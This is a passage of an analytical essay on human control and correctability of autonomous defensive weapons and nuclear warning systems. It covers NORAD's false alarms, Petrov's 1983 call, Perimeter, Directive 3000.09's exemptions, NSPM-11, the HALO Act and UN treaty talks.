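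It is easy to underestimate the effect of losing several safeguards together. Suppose a ship fires on a friendly jet only if the identification equipment, the data link and the crew's own checks all fail, and each fails independently once in 100 flights. The chance of firing on the jet is one in a million per flight. If the equipment and the link are both down, the chance rises 10,000-fold to one in 100, even though the crew's checks are as reliable as before. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote when he signed off on the report that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the group.

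#### Time to decide

Neither the Navy's summary nor the press accounts of the report give the time between detecting the jets and firing at them, but the investigators concluded that watch teams across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They added that the teams had failed to apply the forceful backup they had been trained and certified in. They found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

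There was much less time after the first launch, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. On the carrier, the first sign of trouble came when the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. By then an order could not have prevented either launch, though it could have protected a third jet that the cruiser was tracking but never fired on.

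Cummings could cite the case as more evidence that people under pressure make poor decisions. But a certified machine on the same ship would have worked from the same faulty signals, and the investigators thought the people had enough information to make better decisions. The investigators blamed the captain most heavily, but many of the conditions that an approval to deploy assumes were also missing that night.

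| What the approval relied on | State that night | Event that could have prompted a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Working identification equipment | Intermittent faults, unknown to the new watch | The first repeated fault |
| A reliable data link | Degraded for weeks, down for three hours that evening | Each long outage |
| A ship and carrier group used to working together | Seven of the last 45 days together | The cruiser's return to the group |
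| A crew that knew the flight plan | No part in planning the strike | The order to launch it |

The cruiser's crew could have rechecked the equipment without another full certification by comparing its screens with the carrier's flight schedule as jets came and went. If the equipment failed to identify one friendly jet in five, watching ten flights would have had an 89% chance of revealing at least one failure. The crew could then have stopped treating a missing reply as a sign of hostility, and asked the carrier by voice before firing at anything near its landing path. Asking would have delayed firing by some seconds on a night when real missiles were also in the air.

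The Navy's remedies include the software corrections and 15 training initiatives. The corrections change how ships identify aircraft, so the fleet has to gather new evidence on the function that failed.

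## Nuclear warning and automated retaliation

A president warned of incoming nuclear missiles has minutes to respond, not seconds. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, but according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, a president can't countermand a launch order if the alarm later proves false. In the terms used earlier, E ends when the order goes out.

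### From detection to the last moment to decide

The deadline exists because of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in fixed silos. "Launch under attack" means firing these missiles after an enemy has launched but before its warheads destroy them. The option entered American war plans during the Carter and Reagan years, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents.

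Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a Princeton researcher, estimated a minute-by-minute timeline of what would follow a Russian launch. The table follows his timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), which is one expert's estimate and not an official schedule.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning crews must report their confidence that the threat is real |
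| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of U.S. Strategic Command briefs the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves their identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate it and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
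| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

On these figures, ten minutes pass between the decision and the last ICBM launch. If the first warheads arrive after 27 to 30 minutes, the president must decide by minute 17 to 20, which leaves seven to ten minutes after the briefing. Blair gave ten minutes as the maximum in The Japan Times (2017). NTI's estimate is two to three minutes at best. A president who waited until minute 15 for the radars to confirm the attack would have two to five minutes to decide.

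Submarines can fire from much closer. Warning systems in the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes' notice of a missile launched from off the American coast, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). That is less than the ten minutes Blair allows for carrying out a decision.

However, the deadline applies only to the silos. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers attack hours later. A president could therefore wait for proof and still retaliate. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that waiting lowers the risk of retaliating because of a false alarm, though even one nuclear explosion on American soil would be catastrophic.

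### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack appeared as a real attack on the warning display at NORAD, the joint U.S.–Canadian command that watches for missiles. The same data reached the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and ICBMs. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter, with a covering note by Odom.

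Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed details that a real mass attack could not have produced. The warning satellites were working and showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars detected none. Brown wrote that a conference of officers conclusively rejected the alarm in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. During the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

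Brown assured Carter that a new rule on connecting the test computer had made a repeat of the November failure impossible. Four months later, test data appeared as real data on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). In the first case, software matched a simulated target to a real one. In the second, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. A general was monitoring each test, and staff recognised both errors immediately. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) described the November failure as preventable.

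### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. NORAD started an investigation, but the chip stayed in use.

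At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles and then quickly 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board and start their engines. After six minutes, its screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and soon afterwards it showed 220 as having already landed. Brown gave these timings to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

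Two U.S. senators investigated. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, give three reasons why the officers disbelieved the numbers within minutes:

- The satellites and radars showed no missiles.
- The numbers didn't follow any pattern that a real attack would.
- Different command posts were seeing very different numbers.

Even so, it took 32 minutes to end the conference assessing the threat. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off as part of the conference procedure, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. NORAD's staff could not see the fault because the false numbers never appeared on their screens and they had no display of what NORAD was sending to others.

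Technicians added software to catch the error. The error recurred on 6 June while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause. The new software failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD rejected the numbers almost immediately, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. Afterward, NORAD changed the message format and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

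Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, came within a minute of telephoning the president to report 2,200 incoming missiles. His aide then called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates describes a call at three in the morning, which fits the June alarm well.

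### Why two kinds of sensor matter

These crews routinely dealt with harmless signals. In 1979 they held 1,544 conferences about events that posed no threat and another 78 about launches that might have posed one. Satellites detect heat and radars detect objects, so a single natural event is unlikely to fool both.

If two types of sensor each falsely showed a mass attack for ten minutes once a year, and failed independently, their false alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. That protection disappears if both sets of data pass through one faulty computer. In June 1980, officers at SAC and the Pentagon could check the warning of submarine-launched missiles because some sensors also sent them data without routing it through NORAD.

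Another country's sensors can also detect the precautions taken after a false alarm. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the June alarms, reporters asked whether American alerts could set off Soviet ones and start a chain reaction. A U.S. defence official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

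### Petrov, 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm three years later. Its warning satellites, which were new according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, reported one American ICBM launch and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds registered as rocket flames. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to judge whether the warning was real. The computer rated its data as highly reliable, according to the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*.

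Petrov decided, reportedly after about five minutes, that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and that he didn't trust the new system. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, never confirmed the launches. Accounts differ on whether he kept the alarm to himself or reported it to his superiors as false.

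The case shows that a person can use knowledge the software lacks, here about how a nuclear war would probably begin. In their Lieber Institute article, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp cite it to argue that people need a way to intervene in the decisions of autonomous weapons.

But Petrov had weaker evidence than the American officers, who could see within a minute or so that working sensors contradicted the display. His main argument depended on the small number of missiles. If the satellites had shown 2,000, as NORAD's faulty chip did, the same argument would have been a reason to believe them. His superiors might also have been more willing to believe an alarm, because senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year, as the National Security Archive (2018) documents.

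One success is little evidence of how often such judgement works. If officers in Petrov's position reject nine false alarms in ten, there is a 65% chance that they will report at least one of ten false alarms up the chain as real. Other people would still have to decide whether to launch, and nobody knows what they would have done in 1983.

Petrov's choice would have been defensible even if he had been unsure, because five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet ability to retaliate. A standing rule against retaliating for a small apparent attack before it lands would lead a less perceptive officer to the same choice. The case therefore supports rules that allow people to wait more than it supports relying on one officer's intuition.

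### What Perimeter automated

Soviet leaders also worried about an American strike that would kill them and cut their links to the missiles before they could respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, which people often call the "Dead Hand". The National Security Archive's 2012 account, which draws on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* and on Blair's research, describes it as semi-automatic:

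1. Certain conditions had to be met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders.
2. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch special command rockets.
3. The rockets would transmit launch orders to ICBMs in their silos.

The last step replaced the normal chain of command, but on this account people decided whether to launch the command rockets, so Perimeter would not have started a nuclear war by itself. Blair was still uneasy that it gave launch orders to so few people "with so much automation". The officers would have been deciding without contact with their leaders, and probably with little information beyond the conditions themselves.

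Public evidence does not establish how much freedom they had to refuse, or exactly how the system tested the conditions. Its present state is also uncertain. The Archive thought it may have been operational as late as the early 1990s. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that it was still on duty.

### The case for a response that nobody can call back

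An attacker might hope to escape retaliation by killing the people who would order it. It might also expect survivors to see no point in killing millions more once deterrence had failed. Retaliation that no longer depends on those people removes both hopes. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally that giving up the ability to back down can make a threat more believable.

Let q be the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, G what it would gain from an unanswered strike and L what it would lose if the victim retaliated. A strike is attractive only if

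q < G / (G + L)

If the attacker would lose nine times what it could gain, a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. Automation matters most when a first strike could otherwise push the chance of retaliation below that level. If a country has submarines that an enemy cannot find, and its commanders can still reach them after a first strike, the chance may already be high enough, and automation adds little.

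The argument also requires the attacker to know about the system, and the Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter. Even a secret system could have reduced the pressure on leaders to launch on a doubtful warning, if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths. Automating the last step could therefore have given people more time at the earlier steps.

Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) make a milder argument for speed in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon. They argue that the ability to respond promptly makes an attack less likely because it complicates an enemy's plans. They advise keeping that ability, but they are defending launches that a president orders. They also accept that time pressure may increase the risk of miscalculation, and they recommend better-prepared advisers, earlier warning, and forces and communications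 that can survive an attack, so that a president has less reason to hurry.

### The objection

Automatic retaliation is believable because nobody can stop it, which also means that nobody can correct it if it activates by mistake. Survivors on both sides may learn the cause, but too late to prevent the harm.

Assuming a mistaken launch would do as much harm as a deliberate attack, automatic retaliation is worth having only if it reduces the yearly chance of an attack by more than the yearly chance that it activates by mistake. If it cuts the yearly chance of an attack from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, it must activate by mistake less than once in 2,000 years on average. Under the earlier rule for clean test records, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 years of error-free operation. The American warning system falsely displayed mass attacks four times in seven months.

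Perimeter reportedly required much stronger evidence of an attack than a number on a screen. It was said to wait for nuclear explosions, which a faulty chip cannot cause, so it would not have launched on warning alone. But a single event could meet several of its conditions at once. An accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow, for example, might have registered as an attack and also cut the bunker's links to the leadership, leaving the officers in the bunker as the only remaining check.

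### Promises of human control

The 2022 U.S. Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 commitment is broader because "informing" a decision can include the warning that leads to it.

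As of 2026, both are still political statements rather than treaty obligations, and neither includes inspections. A later president can replace a posture review, and Russia, which inherited Perimeter, was not a party to either.

In the United States, the president alone controls the order to launch nuclear weapons, and a promise to keep a human in the loop would not change that. Military advisers can inform the president, but neither they nor Congress can overrule a launch order, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with this sole authority.

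### AI in the warning system

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing many elements of its nuclear command, control and communications network. By some estimates, the network consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. A promise that covers only the final decision leaves designers free to use AI in most of these systems.

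AI could sort through the harmless signals that warning crews examine every day, which would leave people more time for the doubtful ones. But there has never been a real mass nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated ones. In 1979, NORAD's display showed a simulated attack as real.

Automation bias could also be harder to correct here, because even after years of accurate reports about rocket tests and space launches, the officer on duty would not know how far to trust the first report of an attack.

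The design of the display may matter as much as the accuracy of the software. In June 1980 the officers disbelieved the missile count because the sensor data beside it showed no launches. If a program had combined both into a single statement, such as "attack, 97% confidence", they would have seen no contradiction. A military that wants people to be able to correct such a program would have to show them the satellite and radar data on separate displays that the program cannot alter.

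## What law and policy require

The promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons are political statements. The United States has more detailed rules for conventional weapons, but most of them are Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite without Congress. Bills introduced in 2026 would turn parts of that policy into law, and states meeting in Geneva are discussing international rules.

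### Directive 3000.09

The main U.S. policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Phalanx and Patriot are autonomous weapons in their automatic modes, even though an operator can override them.

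Designers must build these weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive does not define "appropriate" and does not require a person to approve each shot. It does contain more specific rules:

- Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. After fielding, the service must test further changes and watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for new tests.
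- The weapon must complete each engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain an operator's input before continuing.
- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and a display that shows what the system is doing and which actions are left to them.
- If the weapon contains AI, testers must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data.

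The danger of stopping to ask an operator depends on the target's speed. If a gun pauses for ten seconds because a drone has crossed the edge of the permitted area, a drone flying at 50 m/s travels 500 m. A missile at 850 m/s travels 8.5 km in that time, more than the distance at which Phalanx locks on. Commanders who expect fast missiles therefore have to set generous limits beforehand, or the pause rule will stop the gun when the ship most needs it.

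American allies use similarly flexible language. According to The Cove, British policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's principles to appropriate levels of judgement and care. Some vagueness is hard to avoid because one phrase has to cover both a launcher that fires in a fraction of a second and a missile that flies for an hour. But it leaves reviewers with no threshold, in seconds or any other measure, below which human judgement is clearly insufficient.

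### The exemption for defensive weapons

The Pentagon's policy chief, its head of research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. In a second review, before the weapon is fielded, the head of acquisition takes the place of the head of research.

Several uses are exempt from both reviews. The most important exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" (equipment) in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon must be defending an installation with people in it or a crewed platform such as a ship. An aircraft counts as equipment in ordinary military usage even with a pilot aboard, so the wording does not clearly exclude firing at crewed jets.

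The table applies the exemptions to Phalanx and to some counter-drone weapons. These are readings of the text, and the Pentagon could rule differently.

| Weapon and use | Senior review needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewed warship | No | Supervised local defence |
| Counter-drone gun with no automatic mode | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Counter-drone gun in automatic mode, defending a staffed base from a raid | No | Supervised local defence |
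| The same gun guarding an unstaffed depot | Yes | No people at the installation |
| The same gun guarding a deployed column of uncrewed vehicles | No | A separate exemption covers uncrewed vehicles |
| The same gun hunting drones far from anything it defends | Yes | Not local defence |
| Automatic jammer used against drones | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

An exempt weapon must still meet the rules on design, testing, training and legal review. The service must record why the exemption applies before development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use the weapon for anything outside the exempt uses.

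The exemption removes a check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon. Before a non-exempt weapon is fielded, those officials must verify that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, inputs and use, and that tests have shown engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach the battery at Dhahran, and an outside reviewer might have asked about that delay.

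The exemption also contains a tension, because a faster attack strengthens the case for it but leaves the operator less able to supervise. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Phalanx operator in the earlier illustration needed ten seconds to stop the gun but had fewer than six against an object flying at 850 m/s.

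A defender of the exemption could answer that an operator too late to prevent one wrong shot can still prevent a second. This reading is workable at sea, where almost nothing harmless flies like a fast missile, but less so near an airport, where shooting down even one airliner would be unacceptable damage.

The exemption depends on the weapon's intended use, not on how crowded the airspace is. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied jets that they mistook for incoming missiles. Patriot would probably have qualified for the exemption under today's wording, because its crews were supervising the defence of staffed sites against an apparent missile attack.

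The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior reviews for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

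### The presidential order to rewrite the directive

President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It ordered the Secretary of War, his administration's title for the defence secretary, to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum also calls for a yearly review of the directive as a whole, but no individual weapon loses its approval if that review is late.

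It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The 2023 directive was still the latest publicly known version in early December 2026, but the Pentagon can change such documents without announcing it. In April it approved new targeting doctrine without public disclosure, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

The revised doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that faster warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx selects and strikes targets autonomously in automatic mode, so the official's statement can be true only if Phalanx's software does not count as AI.

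NSPM-11 requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with no separate rule for defensive weapons. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. This is close to correctability, but the definition sets no deadline for corrective action, so a gun that nobody could stop during an engagement might still count as controllable if engineers could fix its software the following month.

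Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggests the update may relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while keeping a human in the loop for lethal ones. But the 2023 directive did not require a human in the loop for every lethal weapon. An update could also change a great deal without altering the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", for example by exempting more systems from senior review.

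The memorandum also affects who can correct a system. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's systems were not reliable enough to power them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such frontier model in an autonomous weapon. The dispute therefore has little direct bearing on today's defensive guns.

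Under the clause, a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault in a future weapon cannot switch it off remotely and has to persuade the government to act. But the clause also means that a ship cannot lose its defences during a raid because of a contract dispute or because an enemy has broken into the manufacturer's network.

### Faster approval, thinner monitoring

While the directive's future is uncertain, Hegseth has been shortening the approval process for counter-drone weapons. A memo he signed on 28 September 2026 gives lawyers ten days to review a weapon once they have the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that units can start using the system before the paperwork is complete. The Pentagon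 said the memo did not change the rules on operational use.

The services also may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplicated work, but the rule's effect depends on whether a change in the surroundings counts as material. If a new helicopter route doubles the number of harmless aircraft near a base, the expected number of wrong shots doubles by the earlier formula, even though the gun and its purpose are the same. The directive treats a change in the operating environment as a possible reason for new tests, and a commander could cite that provision to justify another safety review.

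The corrected November memo changed the route for legal reviews of counter-drone work. Vincent reports that the services now send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates that work.

A GAO survey published in October 2026 gives some reason to doubt that people will monitor military AI systems after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the answers of ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool that uses AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, set out in a 2021 memo. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised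 positions by February.

The ten projects were among more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The tenets are also weaker than the directive, because officials treat them as guidance. Still, an official who does not know whether monitoring will take place has probably not budgeted for it.

### The HALO Act

Three days after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a stricter alternative, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act (S. 4697). The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Much of the bill copies the directive, but several provisions go further.

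| | Directive 3000.09 | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|
| If an engagement cannot stay within its limits | End it, or get an operator's input before continuing | End it until an operator and a commander have evaluated the problem |
| Training, tactics and doctrine | Review periodically | Review every quarter |
| Monitoring after fielding | Look for changes that require new tests | Monitor continuously, as far as possible, for changes that require new tests or legal review |
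| Responsibility | Commanders and operators must use appropriate care | A designated commander is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
| Supervised local defence | Exempt from senior review | Exempt, except where the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure |

The limits cover time, area and targets, and the weapon may not widen them without explicit human authorisation. Before an interrupted engagement can resume, the people evaluating it must identify the deficiencies and recommend changes. This requirement suits a drone that can circle or fly home during the evaluation. But if a ship's engagement were interrupted for a one-minute evaluation, a missile travelling at 850 m/s would fly 51 km in that time, nearly twice the distance from the radar horizon to the ship.

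The quarterly review should keep crews' knowledge more current, but it covers only training, tactics, procedures and doctrine. The weapon keeps its permission to operate even if the review finds them inadequate.

#### Two sets of exceptions

Section 4(e) exempts roughly the same uses from senior review as the directive does, but it requires review of a supervised system defending a base or crewed ship if the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The reviewers must then certify that the weapon can effectively distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings. This corrects the directive's main weakness by making the need for review depend partly on what else the weapon might hit.

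A separate, broader exception in section 10(c) lifts the design rules in section 3, including the termination rule, as well as the senior review. It applies when there is too little time for a person to authorise each engagement and when death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. The system must also be used exclusively against incoming munitions, rockets, artillery, mortars or missiles. A second item in the list reads only "unmanned aircraft systems", which could mean defences against drones or the drones themselves. The first reading better fits the heading, "Time-Critical defensive systems".

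A Phalanx that a navy uses only against missiles on the open sea would probably qualify for the exemption, and the bill's testing requirements would be the main ones that still applied. Near a town, falling shells could foreseeably injure someone, so all of the bill's rules would apply. If an attack there took the gun outside its set limits, the termination rule would require it to stop for an evaluation while missiles were still arriving. The drafters could avoid this by keeping the senior review for guns used near towns and exempting them only from the termination rule.

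Patriot and Aegis probably would not qualify under section 10(c), because their operators also use them against crewed aircraft. Whether a counter-drone gun qualifies depends on how a court or the Pentagon interprets the second item, and on whether helicopters share the airspace.

The bill's weapons rules cover only weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets or courses of action. A separate list of prohibited uses of AI also applies to work outside weapons, such as logistics and intelligence analysis. The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, and is so broad that it might include even Phalanx's older rule-based software.

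#### Records and existing weapons

The bill would make it easier to correct systems between engagements by requiring records of target data, the software's decision logic and the operators' actions. It would also create a central collection of reports on incidents, failures and unintended behaviour, which could reveal a fault that several ships share. Because the record-keeping rule is in section 3, it would not apply to weapons exempt under section 10(c). This seems a mistake, because keeping a record need not delay a shot.

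Weapons already in service would need a review within about a year of the bill becoming law. The defence secretary would have to stop using any system unless he could confirm that it met the applicable rules. Yet the same provision calls for any justification for "continued use" while engineers fix the problem. Congress would have to resolve that contradiction before a navy could know whether it had to switch off guns that failed the review.

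### The 2027 defence bill

The annual defence authorisation bill has a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill, because Congress has passed one every year for decades. The Senate committee's version for 2027 would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That version would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but again does not define those levels.

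The House committee's version would instead direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would cover software that draws up target lists hours before an attack, when people have time to check its work.

A third proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would add rules on the review and verification of autonomous weapons to title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces.

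Congress had apparently not finished the defence bill by early December 2026. In October, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the final text as still open. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that in December the Pentagon still hoped to work with Congress on powers for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

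Published summaries of the two versions do not mention a special rule for defensive weapons. If the final act copied the directive's tests, the Navy would have to test Phalanx much as it does now, but a defence secretary acting alone could no longer drop those tests. The final wording would determine whether the senior-review exemption also became law.

### The United Nations talks

The Group of Governmental Experts has two more years to turn its September 2026 text on human judgement and control into an instrument. The Pentagon's directive has an exemption for defensive weapons, but no such exemption appears in published accounts of the text.

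The group has also left room for such weapons by keeping the meaning of control flexible, an approach that the United States, Russia and Türkiye all favour. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic under set limits could then be exercising enough control, but a state would also be able to claim that it controlled a much less predictable weapon.

Human Rights Watch has complained that the September text no longer mentions predictability or reliability. This complaint is especially relevant to fast defensive weapons. If a gun fires before anyone can intervene, people control it mainly by knowing in advance what it will do, so a text that affirms human control but omits predictability gives little guidance about such a gun.

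The ICRC has proposed firmer rules since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the presence of civilians, together with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. Phalanx on the open sea could satisfy most of these limits, because it attacks objects at short range and civilians are usually absent. The requirement for timely intervention is harder to meet, for the same reason as under the American definition of supervision. For a Patriot battery beside a busy air route, the limit on civilian presence would also be hard to meet.

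A treaty has considerable support. According to The Cove, 42 states told the expert group in a joint statement in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. Many supporters favour two tiers, with some autonomous weapons banned and the others regulated. Most ship and base defences would presumably fall in the regulated tier.

The convention works by consensus, however, so the United States or Russia could block a binding instrument. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. They might also stay out of one on autonomous weapons, which would then not cover their own forces' use of Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Pantsir.

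## Whether periodic renewal restores correctability

Periodic renewal is a rule under which permission to operate ends on a set date unless someone with authority grants it again. Few American rules for fielded weapons work this way, and the yearly policy review under NSPM-11 does not. The argument for renewal has four steps:

1. Faults and drift build up without anyone noticing.
2. A deadline forces someone to look for them.
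3. If permission lapses by default, an official can refuse it by doing nothing.
4. People therefore regain the power to correct the system.

The argument is attractive for weapons that fire within seconds because periodic renewal moves human judgement to a time when people have weeks to think. Some renewal schemes have run long enough to show where the argument holds.

### Faults that nobody notices

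Hidden faults, such as Patriot's clock error at Dhahran, build up at very different rates. *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (2024) reports that defects in American nuclear weapons have accumulated at less than 1% per quarter century. Extrapolating from that record would give the weapons a life of more than 2,000 years, but the article warns against this because small changes in the materials might add up and cause a sudden failure.

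Software that keeps learning can change much faster. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, notes that a system may be substantially different 90 days after its assessment. Even if a gun's rules are fixed, the air traffic around it changes.

Periodic renewal may also help when faults are already known. USS *Gettysburg* reportedly deployed with known problems in its identification equipment and data link. A renewal date could have forced someone to decide whether the ship should keep its full permission to fire.

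### How long a fault lasts

Suppose a force checks a system every T months, and each check has a probability d of finding a given fault. A fault that appears at a random moment waits half an interval, on average, for its first check. Finding it takes 1/d checks on average, and each check after the first adds another T months. The average life of a fault is therefore

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

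The last column of the table assumes that a new fault appears, on average, 36 months after engineers repair the previous one.

| Checks | d | Average life of a fault | Chance that the system is faulty on a random day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.5 | 18 months | 33% |
| Quarterly, equally thorough | 0.5 | 4.5 months | 11% |
| Quarterly, but routine | 0.15 | 18.5 months | 34% |
| Yearly, very thorough | 0.9 | 7.3 months | 17% |
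| Any schedule, if the tests never reproduce the failing condition | 0 | No limit | Rises towards 100% |

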